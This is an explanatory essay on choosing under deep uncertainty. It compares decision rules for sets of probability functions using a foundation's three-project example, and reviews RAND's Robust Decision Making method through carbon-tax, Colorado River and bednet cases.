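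*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built on language models against prices in actively traded prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The system alone was less accurate than the market, but combining the two was more accurate than the market alone. A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one if it makes different mistakes, and the researchers could measure the improvement because the questions had answers.

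### Outcomes that nobody will score

Forecasters rarely wait long for those answers. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the longest tests, which scored judgements made in 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Without the scores, nobody could have been sure which of these subjects expertise helped with.

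The error-spread identity holds even if the models have no track record, and it applies to forecasts for the year 3000 as well as for next week. But it only compares the average with the models that went into it. If all of them are badly wrong about the distant future, the average can be too.

Unlike the identity, the calculation for five models assumes that each model is right with probability 0.6. Someone with no record of how often such models have been right may have to allow that, as a group, they are as likely to mislead as to inform. Suppose the probability that each is right is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4, and is the same for all five. Five positive answers then leave the probability of a positive effect at exactly 0.5. If the person is 60% confident that the figure is 0.6, the answers raise the probability of a positive effect to about 0.58. Adding models does not remove the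 doubt about whether models of this kind point in the right direction, so even a thousand unanimous models could not raise that probability above 0.6.

Lehtinen's work suggests an indirect way to reduce that doubt. Nobody can yet check a prediction of temperatures in 2100, but the same models reproduce past warming. If both results depend on the same components, such as the effect of carbon dioxide, the past record lends some support to the prediction. Models without the added carbon dioxide fail to reproduce the observed rise of about 1°C, which suggests this component matters. Lehtinen requires both results to be robust, because otherwise the prediction might depend on a false assumption that was not used to explain past warming.

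Part of the bednet case could meet this standard. Demographers can check how birth rates responded when child mortality fell, and if models reproduce those changes, their predictions for the next few decades deserve some trust. Whether a larger population makes the following centuries better or worse is harder to determine. No comparable record links population size to results that far ahead, so a model's success with birth rates gives little support to its predictions about those centuries.

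The foundation choosing among A, B and C is in an even weaker position. Project C has a positive expected value under all five probability functions, but this agreement is little evidence that C's total effects are good, because the functions are not independent measurements and all of them leave out whatever the foundation has never thought of. The foundation may still have a reason to choose C if a sensible rule for acting without a single probability function favours options that do well under all five.

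## Rules for choosing when several probability functions are allowed

Decision theorists have proposed many rules for choosing with a representor, and most of them arguably identify the robust option. Even with just the foundation's five probability functions, these rules give different results. The table shows how five of the rules score the three projects (A, B and C) and doing nothing (N).

| Rule | What the score measures | A | B | C | N | Choice |
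|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Lowest expected value | −60 | −3 | 1 | 0 | C |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | Average of highest and lowest expected value | 20 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | A |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret (lower is better) | 61 | 88 | 98 | 100 | A |
| Domain criterion | Number of functions under which the option is best | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Robust satisficing, threshold 5 | Number of functions under which the value is at least 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | B |

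Three other rules sort options into permissible and impermissible without scoring them. Maximality and the Liberal rule allow A, B and C, while the Conservative rule rules out every option, including N. An adviser who tells the foundation to "choose the robust option" could therefore mean any of the three projects, depending on the rule she has in mind.

### The worst-case rule

MaxMinEU, short for "maximise the minimum expected utility", ranks options by their lowest expected value across the representor. If R is the representor and EV(o, P) is the expected value of option o under function P, the rule selects the option with the largest value of

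min EV(o, P), taken over all P in R.

C's lowest value is 1, and every other option has a lower minimum.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, motivate the rule with a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Two urns each hold 100 balls, which are red or black. The first urn has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the second is unknown. A person wins $100 for betting on the right colour. People often don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability function produces these preferences, because it would have to give each colour in the second urn a probability below one half.

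A set of probability functions can produce a preference for betting on the first urn if bets are ranked by their lowest expected payoff. If the chance of red in the second urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet that pays $100 on either colour has a lowest expected payoff of $30, compared with $50 for the first urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions follows the rule, ranking options by their lowest expected value over some set of probability functions. Most of the conditions, such as transitivity, are standard, but two are special. Under certainty independence, mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them. Under uncertainty aversion, if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, half a bet on red plus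 half a bet on black pays $50 whatever the colour, so the mixture removes the uncertainty.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) acknowledge in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* that this set need not be the one the evidence allows. The theorem derives the set from the person's preferences. A foundation could satisfy every condition while considering only P1, P2 and P3 and acting on the worst case among them. It would then choose A, whose lowest value under those three is 10.

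Gilboa and colleagues give an argument that connects the set of probability functions to the evidence. They begin with a unanimity rule, under which a person can justify a preference to others only if every function in the set supports it. This leaves many pairs of options unranked, but the person still has to choose, so Gilboa and colleagues add two conditions. Her final preferences must agree with the unanimous ones, and she must not prefer an uncertain option to a sure one unless every function rates the uncertain option at least as highly. Together with some standard conditions, these imply the worst-case rule over the same set of functions. Gilboa and colleagues admit that the condition about sure options is very demanding and that critics often find the rule extreme.

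If N counts as a sure option worth zero, this argument favours C. The foundation may not prefer A or B to N, because each has a negative value under some function, while C is better than N under all five. But doing nothing isn't a sure option, because the future without the projects is also uncertain. The table doesn't show this uncertainty because it measures every value relative to N. Suppose the future without any project is worth −1,000 under P1 and 0 under the other functions. The worst totals are then −900 with A, −988 with B, −998 with C and −1,000 with N, so the worst-case rule selects A. Someone who cares how well the future goes has reason to look at these totals, and the case for C then depends on assumptions about the future without the projects.

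Mogensen and Thorstad object that the rule gives the most extreme functions too much influence. If B were worth 1,000 under each of P1 to P4, the rule would still select C, because B loses 3 units under P5. Gilboa and colleagues discuss one possible reply, which is to apply the rule to a smaller set of functions than the evidence allows. That would help B if the smaller set excluded P5, but the foundation would need a reason to exclude it.

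When a person makes several choices, the worst-case rule can also leave her with less than she would have been sure to get by choosing differently. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, describes two successive decisions. In the first, a person can take 1 unit for sure, or a bet that pays 3 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. In the second, she can take another sure unit, or a bet that pays 3 if it doesn't rain and nothing otherwise. If the probability of rain could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet has a lowest expected value of 0.9, so she takes the sure unit both times and ends up with 2. Taking both bets would have paid 3 whether or not it rained.

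A person who knows that both decisions are coming can avoid this by applying the rule to the two bets together, which have a lowest expected value of 3. Pettigrew later rejects the worst-case rule for other reasons, but doubts that this example refutes it, because a rule that does badly in one sequence of choices may do well in others. Adam Elga has used sequences of choices to argue against rules for sets of probabilities in general, and Chandler disputes his argument in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*.

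### Averaging the best and worst cases

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule. It gives a weight w, between 0 and 1, to an option's best case and the remaining weight to its worst case. Hurwicz applied it to outcomes in different states of the world. The version for representors applies it to expected values:

score = w × highest expected value + (1 − w) × lowest expected value.

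With w = 0.5, A scores (100 − 60)/2 = 20 and wins easily. With w = 0, the rule is the same as MaxMinEU. In the foundation's case, C wins if w is below about 0.29, B wins if it is between 0.29 and 0.39, and A wins if it is higher. A moderate change in w is therefore enough to move the foundation from the safest project to the riskiest, even if, as a defender can say, w expresses the foundation's attitude to uncertainty and not a belief that needs evidence.

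The main defence of looking only at the extremes is a theorem by Hurwicz, which he and Kenneth Arrow later refined. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified version. It assumes that a person cannot assign probabilities to the states, and imposes these conditions:

- Her preferences are transitive.
- An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and one that is better in every state is better overall.
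- It makes no difference which state has which payoff.
- If neither of two options distinguishes between two states, merging those states into one does not change the ranking.

The option (0, 10, 10) pays 0 in the first of three states and 10 in the other two, while (10, 0, 0) pays 10 in the first and 0 in the others. Each option pays the same amount in the second and third states, so the person can merge those states. The comparison is then between (0, 10) and (10, 0), which are equally good because it makes no difference which state has which payoff. For the same reason, (10, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 10), so (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) are equally good. Any option that pays 0, some middle amount and 10 lies between these two, so the middle amount never matters.

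This result is surprising because (0, 10, 10) is better than (0, 0, 10) in one state and worse in none. If the person also insists on preferring an option that is better in this way, the conditions contradict each other. The post concludes that considering only the best and worst cases is too restrictive. A reader's comment suggests in defence that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the middle cases.

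Mogensen and Thorstad also object to the Hurwicz rule's reliance on extreme functions. They imagine two tax policies that perform about equally well when markets behave as textbooks describe, and about equally badly when markets fail severely. One does better when markets fail moderately, so it seems more robust. But this advantage doesn't affect its score under the Hurwicz rule, and the other policy ranks higher if it is even slightly better at the extremes. Similarly, if A were worth −59 under P2, P3 and P4, it would do harm under four functions out of five and still score 20.

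### Minimax regret

Regret is how far an option falls short of the best available option under a given probability function. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1954, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best values in the foundation's five columns are 100, 40, 10, 5 and 1, and an option's regret in each column is the best value minus the option's own value.

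| Option | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 61 | 61 |
| B | 88 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 88 |
| C | 98 | 38 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 98 |
| N | 100 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 100 |

The rule selects A because choosing A means giving up at most 61 units, while choosing any other option means giving up at least 88 if P1 is right. The rule gives a missed benefit the same weight as an equal harm, so the cautious options do badly.

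Regret has an advantage over the worst-case and Hurwicz rules because it depends only on differences within a column. It therefore doesn't matter what the future without the projects is worth under each function. For example, subtracting 1,000 from every entry under P1 leaves all the regrets unchanged.

The rule's main fault is menu dependence: adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose the foundation discovers a fourth project, D, worth −200 under P1 to P4 and 90 under P5. D would be a bad choice, with a regret of 300 under P1. But it raises the best value under P5 from 1 to 90, so every other option's regret under P5 rises by 89.

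| Option | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 150 | 150 |
| B | 88 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 93 | 93 |
| C | 98 | 38 | 9 | 4 | 89 | 98 |
| N | 100 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 90 | 100 |
| D | 300 | 240 | 210 | 205 | 0 | 300 |

The foundation now chooses B instead of A, although neither project has changed and the foundation has learned nothing about their effects.

A defender can reply that the menu should matter, because D makes it possible to gain 90 units under P5, and a foundation that chooses A misses that larger gain. Lempert and his colleagues at RAND defend regret by arguing that policymakers want choices that will not look foolish in retrospect compared with the alternatives they had. This explains why an official might care about regret, but it is a weaker reason for a foundation whose aim is to do good, since the people its project affects are no better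 or worse off because it rejected D. Mogensen and Thorstad also think that avoiding menu dependence matters much more than avoiding embarrassment.

### Counting the functions that favour an option

Martin Starr's domain criterion, from 1966, selects the option with the highest expected value under the most probability functions. Starr considered every possible assignment of probabilities to the states and weighted them equally. He wanted to improve on the older practice of giving each state equal probability, because he thought it made the choice too sensitive to one particular assignment. Applied to the foundation's five functions, his rule selects A, which is best under three of them.

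The domain criterion ignores how much an option wins or loses by. A would still win if its value under P5 were −60,000 instead of −60. The criterion also has its own form of menu dependence. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the probability functions to voters who each support one candidate. If 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone, the combined policy wins. If the ballot instead lists two versions of the combined policy, one with larger subsidies and one with smaller, its supporters may split equally between them, and the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each version.

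The same thing could happen to A if the foundation can carry it out in three slightly different ways, each best under a different one of P1, P2 and P3. Each version is then best under only one function, so all three tie with B and C. Since anyone can divide a project into versions, this makes the choice depend on how the foundation lists its options.

Robust satisficing avoids this by selecting the option whose expected value is at least a fixed threshold t under the largest share of the representor. With t = 5, B meets the threshold under four functions and A under three, so the foundation chooses B. Other thresholds give other answers. Both counting rules also assume that it makes sense to say how many functions favour an option.

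Mogensen and Thorstad liken robust satisficing to approval voting, in which people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. People who favour one version of the combined policy would probably approve of the other, so dividing the policy into versions no longer helps the tax. More generally, if the threshold is fixed, adding an option never makes a losing option win.

This defence does not cover RAND's usual practice of defining "good enough" by small regret. If the foundation accepts a regret of up to 5, A and B tie, because each is acceptable under three functions. Adding D raises B's regret under P5 from 4 to 93, so A wins. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold. They add that this suits decisions about global catastrophes, since a runaway greenhouse effect that ended life on Earth would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it.

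Satisficing ignores how far an option lies above or below the threshold, so B would still win if it lost 3,000 units under P5 instead of 3. An option can also tie with a strictly better one. If a new version of B were worth one unit more under every function, the two versions would tie, because each would meet the threshold under four functions. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that robust satisficing can be one requirement among several, so the foundation could reject the worse version on other grounds.

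Supporters of approval voting also claim that it is more likely to elect the candidate who beats each rival in a two-way majority vote. In the foundation's table, that candidate is A, which is better than B, C and N under three of the five functions. Satisficing with a threshold of 5, however, selects B. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that another voting method may turn out to be better, and that this is the main obstacle to their defence.

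### Rules that only exclude options

Maximality excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every function in the representor. C is better than N under all five functions, so maximality excludes doing nothing. No option is better than A, B or C under all five, so the foundation may choose any of these three. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes maximality as a natural generalisation of maximising expected value. If the representor contains only one function, the two rules are the same.

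Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, explains maximality in terms of prices. If one option is better than another under every function in the set, a person should be willing to pay something to get the first instead of the second, which shows a clear preference. If the functions disagree about which is better, she has no such preference, and maximality does not rank either option above the other.

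The Liberal rule, which many authors call E-admissibility, allows an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one function. A is best under P1, B under P4 and C under P5, but N is never best, so the Liberal rule gives the same verdict as maximality here. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that maximality, E-admissibility and the worst-case rule all exclude an option if another is better under every function. The rules can still differ on which of the remaining options they allow.

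Troffaes gives an example of such a disagreement. A coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and a person chooses among six bets, four of which matter here.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet | 4 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Tails bet | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| Mixed bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Sure payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The tails bet is best if the probability of heads is below 40%, the mixed bet if it is between 40% and two thirds, and the heads bet if it is higher. The best of these three is always worth at least 2.4, so the sure payment is never the best option, and the Liberal rule excludes it. Maximality allows it because no single bet is better than the sure payment at every probability in the range. The worst-case rule requires the sure payment, even though it is not the best option at any probability the person considers possible.

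The Liberal rule also depends on whether the representor includes averages of its members. Once project D is available, C is no longer best under any of the five functions, so the Liberal rule excludes it. But an average with 40% weight on P4 and 60% on P5 gives C an expected value of 1, compared with 0.2 for B, −26 for D and −44 for A. If the representor includes that average, C is permissible again. As Mogensen and Thorstad note, many philosophers follow Isaac Levi in thinking that a representor should include all such averages. Adding them does not change which options are maximal, because if one option is better than another under all five functions, it is also better under every average of them.

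*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes a criterion between maximality and E-admissibility. It lets the user set how far an option that passes maximality may depart from being best under some probability function.

An obvious objection to both rules is that they permit too many options. The foundation wanted help choosing among A, B and C, and learns only that it should not do nothing. A defender can reply that the evidence supports no more than this, and that a rule that selected one project would have to rely on something other than the evidence. The foundation may then choose on other grounds, or arbitrarily. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a different objection, that a single probability function can keep an option permissible no matter how many other functions count against it.

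The Conservative rule allows an option only if it has the highest expected value under every function. Since A, B and C are each best under some function, no option passes. This is a serious fault in a rule for action, because the foundation must choose one of the four options and the rule forbids them all, even doing nothing. The rule works better as a test of whether the disagreement between functions matters. When an option passes, the foundation can choose it without deciding which function is right or which of the other rules to follow.

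### Using a rule to choose a rule

Each rule gives plausible answers in some examples and strange ones in others, so comparing examples may never settle which rule is best. Pettigrew proposes a test that doesn't rely on intuitions about examples. He treats choosing a rule as a decision, and checks whether each rule, when applied to that decision, permits choosing itself. He argues that using the correct rule could never be irrational, so any rule that fails the test is incorrect.

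Pettigrew's main calculations concern a person who will later choose between two options whose payoffs depend on which of two states is actual. She does not yet know the payoffs, and treats every combination of values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of the first state lies in an interval. Pettigrew compares the established rules with the simple alternative of maximising expected value using the interval's midpoint as the probability.

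Maximality and the Liberal rule fail for the intervals Pettigrew examined, because the midpoint rule has a higher expected payoff under every function in the representor. The worst-case rule fails for many intervals, including 0.1 to 0.3, because the midpoint rule has a better worst case. Pettigrew also describes a three-option problem in which the Liberal rule has a higher expected payoff than maximality under every function.

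These results count against the rules only if the person can justify treating all payoffs as equally likely. Someone who has no single probability function for the effects of bednets may also have none for the decisions she will face. Pettigrew acknowledges this assumption and the restriction to two options and two states, and extends his results to only a few other cases. The midpoint rule also brings back the arbitrary choice of a single probability that people use representors to avoid.

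## Robust Decision Making: testing plans against thousands of simulated futures

The rules in the last section all start from a finished table of options and their values. Robust Decision Making, or RDM, is a method for producing that table and redesigning any poor options in it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed it at RAND around 2000, and planners have used it mainly for water, energy and climate policy.

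The method grew out of an argument about war games. In the early 1980s, RAND was investing heavily in computer simulations of combat. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British task force had a long voyage ahead, and everyone knew which forces each side had. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the battle. The modellers declined because they thought their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful that insight was if nobody could trust the model's predictions.

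In RDM, even a model that is useless for forecasting can help people find the conditions under which a plan would fail. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) still describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

### The procedure

In an RDM study, the people responsible for the decision, often together with the people it affects, first list the available actions, the uncertain factors outside their control, and the measures they will use to judge the results. Analysts then build a simulation that calculates those measures for any combination of actions and values of the uncertain factors.

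The analysts run each candidate plan through the simulation many times, changing the values of the uncertain factors each time. They call each combination of values a future. Older forms of scenario planning used two or three futures written by hand, whereas an RDM study may use thousands. Nobody has to agree on how likely each future is before the testing starts.

The next step is scenario discovery, a search for a short description of the futures in which a plan misses its goals. Suppose a city tests a reservoir plan in 1,000 futures and runs short of water in 200 of them. An algorithm might find that most of the shortages occur when rainfall drops by more than 10% and the population grows by more than 30%. Analysts judge such a description by two measures:

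- Coverage is the share of all the plan's failures that fit the description.
- Density is the share of the futures fitting the description in which the plan fails.

If 180 futures fit the description and the plan fails in 150 of them, coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and density is 150/180, or 83%. A looser description might fit 400 futures, including 190 of the failures, which would raise coverage to 95% but lower density to 47.5%. The analysts also want a simple description, since one with ten conditions might fit the failures almost perfectly but be too complicated to be useful. A common algorithm for finding such descriptions, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the futures and repeatedly cuts a thin slice from the edge of one factor's range, choosing cuts that raise the density.

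These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on which futures the analysts chose to run. The city's plan fails in 20% of the futures. If the analysts had included twice as many futures that fit the first description, with the same proportion of failures among them, the plan would have failed in 350 futures out of 1,180, or 30%, even though the risk to the city would be the same.

Once the planners know where a plan fails, they revise it. They can try to make the dangerous conditions less likely, for example by limiting new housing, or prepare for them, for example by buying a site for a desalination plant. They can also choose signposts to monitor for early warning, such as the reservoir's level. They then simulate the revised plan, and the cycle repeats until the participants accept a plan or decide they need different options. The resulting plans are usually adaptive, meaning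 they include rules for changing course as new information arrives.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, used an early form of the method to ask whether governments should subsidise low-emission energy as well as tax carbon. Standard economic theory favours the tax alone unless markets fail in another way. For example, too few people may adopt a technology early, because early users bring down its cost and show how well it works but receive none of the benefit this brings to others.

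The simulation contained many producers, each choosing among energy sources with high emissions (such as coal), medium emissions (such as gas), and low emissions (such as renewables). The producers differed in how they weighed cost against performance and in how much risk they would accept. They learned about a technology partly by consulting others who had used it. Higher energy costs and damage from climate change both slowed economic growth.

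The model had more than 40 parameters, and the evidence about many of them was poor. Robalino and Lempert set a plausible range for each uncertain parameter. They also required the model to reproduce the energy market and carbon emissions of 1995, and ruled out technologies that spread from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years. A computer search found 1,611 combinations of parameter values that met these requirements. Projected emissions during the 21st century still ranged from about 1 billion to more than 30 billion tonnes of carbon a year, so fitting the model to 1995 data did little to narrow the range.

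Robalino and Lempert compared three policies:

- The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but dropped back to $100 if the world economy shrank.
- The subsidy paid 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended for good once that technology had half the market, or if it had less than 20% after 15 years.
- The combined policy used both.

To find out which uncertainties mattered most, Robalino and Lempert analysed how each parameter affected the chance that low-emission technology would have more than a fifth of the market in 2045. They selected four: how quickly costs fall as use grows, how many other users each producer consults, how averse producers are to risk, and how much their preferences differ. They then ran the policies on a grid of values for these four and a fifth, the severity of climate damage, with all other parameters fixed at their averages. They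 scored each policy by its regret, measured in the present value of world output from 1995 to 2045.

The tax alone did best when producers were similar, costs fell little with use, and producers learned little from one another. When producers differed more and these effects were larger, the combined policy did better, and it also made economic growth less variable. The subsidy alone was never a good response to climate change.

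Differences between producers matter because a subsidy works by moving those who are already inclined to switch, and no such group exists if everyone has the same preferences. With the other parameters at moderate values, the combined policy did better when risk aversion was low or high, and the tax did better in between. Producers who don't mind risk will probably adopt the technology anyway, and a cheap subsidy speeds this up. Among very cautious producers, a few bad early experiences can delay adoption for years, so a subsidy may be worth its higher cost.

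Robalino and Lempert asked what probabilities would make a policymaker prefer each policy, rather than estimating how likely these conditions were. She would prefer the combined policy if she thought there was at least about a one-in-three chance that the wider benefits of early adoption were important. A threshold below one half makes sense if the combined policy gains more when those benefits are important than it loses when they are not. For example, if it gains 2 units of output in the first case and loses 1 unit in the second, it breaks even at a probability of one third.

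This way of presenting results lets people with different beliefs use the same analysis, but it still relies on some assumptions about probability. Robalino and Lempert combined four of the parameters into an index with six levels, from negligible wider benefits to large ones. They took the probability the policymaker gave to the lowest level and divided the rest equally among the other five. Someone who expects the benefits to be real but small would put most of the remaining probability on the second level, and would probably need a higher probability that the benefits are more than negligible before preferring the combined policy.

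As a final check, they had a computer search about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for cases in which the tax alone did better. It found some, such as those where producers did not learn from each other and those where the cost of energy had no effect on growth. At other points, the results varied so much from run to run that they could not tell which policy was better. They considered the search strong support for their conclusion, but not proof.

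Robalino and Lempert also acknowledged that the model's account of how producers learn was almost certainly a poor description of real networks, and that they could not match the learning parameters to any data. An earlier version of the model, which tied climate damage to each year's emissions instead of the amount accumulated in the atmosphere, favoured the combined policy less. The policy's robustness across parameter values therefore depended partly on the damage equation, which was the same in every run.

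### Planning for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. In 2010, the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with the seven states that share it, began a study of whether the supply would last until 2060. RAND researchers helped the bureau apply RDM.

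The study combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical records and reconstructions of the ancient climate, and others from climate models. A simulation of the river and its 12 main reservoirs calculated the results month by month.

One goal was for the upper states to pass at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year to the lower states, averaged over ten years. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Another was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

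Scenario discovery showed that the lower states were in danger if the river's long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Fifteen million is the amount that a 1922 agreement divides among the seven states. The historical record includes conditions this dry, but the conditions that endangered the upper states' goal appeared only in projections of future climate.

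The participants then put together four portfolios of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. Each year in the simulation, a manager checked the levels of the two largest reservoirs and the previous five years of river flow, and started the next measure on the list only when these dropped below set thresholds. In futures with a declining supply, the two portfolios that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A portfolio that favoured environmental measures cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion a year but protected the lake less well.

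The analysis did not determine how much a more reliable supply was worth. In follow-up work published in 2015, Bloom, a researcher at RAND, varied the thresholds and found that no version was best in every case. Acting early reduced shortages but could cost more, while waiting left larger shortages in dry futures. He also estimated that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was around 30%, the study's measures would probably not be enough, and the region would need more radical changes such as water markets or new pricing.

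The states and the Bureau later developed the measures that looked worthwhile in most futures. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) cites the unexpected length and severity of the region's drought as evidence that the uncertainty is deep. But planners can at least measure the water in Lake Mead and change their plans when it drops.

### Evidence that the method improves decisions

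Researchers have tested how people respond to parts of the method. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants were asked to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and great uncertainty. Some used a tool that presented the uncertainty as scenarios, and others one that presented it as a forecast. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose strategies that did well over the full range of uncertainty significantly more often. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

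The experiment shows that scenarios can change what people choose, but the change is an improvement only if robust strategies are the right ones. The Center for Climate Systems Research's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, a description of the project, outlines a plan to measure how often participants found the "right" strategy for a hypothetical fishery. Researchers can define a right answer in advance for a fishery they design, but nobody can do that for a policy whose effects last for centuries. Focusing more on the worst cases can also be a mistake, as when following the worst-case rule means giving up a large gain to avoid a small loss.

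Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied scenario discovery. Analysts can often describe a plan's failures more simply and accurately by merging several uncertain factors into one, for example by combining rainfall and evaporation into "net water supply". In two experiments, users preferred these descriptions mainly when the merged factors were conceptually similar. Experts said that scenarios written by people were easier to understand and more useful for deciding what a study should cover, but that computer-generated ones contained more relevant information and were better for comparing and choosing options.

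The evidence on scenario planning in general is also thin. Phadnis (2017) reviewed the literature and found only three experiments on whether it influences managers' judgement, all with students. Two tested its effect on confidence and had opposite results. In the third, participants who used scenarios were less sensitive to how a problem was worded and rated their own decisions more highly. A separate field study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher returns, but this correlation could also arise because successful companies can afford more planning.

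Lempert and his colleagues accept that experience must show whether RDM leads to better decisions than traditional methods. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this test is not yet possible for long-term policy. The tools are only a few decades old, the policies will play out over much longer periods, and the existing studies measure how people use and perceive the tools today. Evidence that traditional forecasting fails under deep uncertainty does little to show that RDM is better, because it supports every alternative to forecasting equally.

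A defender could argue indirectly that RDM suits what psychologists know about human judgement, since it counteracts overconfidence and makes people consider futures they would otherwise ignore. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that there is very little evidence about which decision procedures produce good results over long periods, and that if there were more, the uncertainty would not be so deep. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing must rest mainly on its plausibility as a principle of choice. For reservoirs and fisheries, the evidence could improve within a few decades, because results arrive soon enough to compare methods.

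### What the method needs

RDM doesn't require agreed probabilities, but it does need a model that links actions to outcomes, a bounded range for each uncertain factor, and some measure of success. The Colorado study had all three. For the total value of the far future, the most serious obstacle is the lack of such a model.

In the bednet case, analysts could write equations that connect population size to how well people live in later centuries, but they have no data to test those equations against. Modeling the carbon tax was easier because the study ran only to 2045, but using a different equation for climate damage still changed the results.

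Without a tested model, the ranges are arbitrary too. Suppose saving lives with bednets has a direct benefit of 1, and the resulting larger population has a further effect k on later centuries. The total, 1 + k, is positive when k is greater than −1. If analysts let k vary from −5 to 5 and space their futures evenly, bednets do good overall in 60% of them. The share is 51% with a range from −50 to 50, and about 92% with a range from −2 to 10. Robalino and Lempert could use data from 1995 to discard many combinations of parameters, but no current data rule out any of these values of k.

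In this example, scenario discovery would find that bednets fail when k is below −1, with coverage and density both at 100%. But a donor would learn only that bednets do harm on balance if their distant effects are bad enough, which she already knew.

Disagreement about the measure of success is less damaging, because analysts can score the same futures by several measures, such as one that counts additional lives as a benefit and one that does not. If a plan did well on both, the donor would not have to choose between the measures. If it did well on only one, she would have a clear description of the conflict but no way to resolve it.

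The method's robustness comes mainly from the ability to change course, which the far future also weakens. A water manager who sees a reservoir falling can start building a desalination plant. But today's donors have no signpost that would reveal the value of k, and by the time anyone could estimate it, the people the nets saved would already have had generations of descendants.

Redesigning the plan may help more. If the donor worries mainly about population size, she could combine bednets with a family planning programme large enough to leave the population unchanged. In the simple model, k then has no effect and the total is positive. But this removes only the uncertainty the model includes, and the family planning programme will have distant effects of its own.

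Effects missing from the model are a problem for any method. Mogensen and Thorstad note that RDM reduces unawareness to some extent, because the computer tests combinations nobody would have thought of and the participants keep looking for new plans. They also consider the idea that a plan that does acceptably in every imagined future is more likely to avoid disaster in unimagined ones, but they are not sure whether to endorse it.

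Engineering offers some support for that suggestion. A bridge that can carry several times its expected load will often survive stresses that its designers overlooked, because most unexpected threats to a bridge are extra loads and the engineer can prepare for them by making it stronger. But someone who is clueless about the long-run effects of bednets does not know whether the missing effects are good or bad on balance, and so cannot tell what would count as a safety margin.

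### Framing a decision and making it

Practitioners can answer many of these criticisms by saying that the critics expect too much of the method. Lempert and three colleagues wrote in 2006 that "RDM does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs for people to think about. The philosopher Casey Helgeson similarly argues that research on deep uncertainty is mainly about how to frame a decision, while decision theory focuses on how to choose once it is framed.

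The carbon tax study supports this defence. A policymaker who rejected its conclusion could still learn that the choice depends on how much early users help everyone else, and how likely she would have to think such help is before adding a subsidy. The bednet model is less informative because it has only one uncertain factor. A fuller version could show a donor which of her assumptions affect the verdict within the next fifty years and which she can ignore.

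Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that framing a decision can be separated so sharply from choosing. Analysts can't decide which information to emphasise without some idea of what makes a decision good. Lempert himself wrote in 2002 that robustness and satisficing are particularly appropriate criteria when uncertainty is deep, which is advice about how to choose. Scenario discovery also requires someone to define failure before the search begins, and a different threshold for failure would produce different scenarios.

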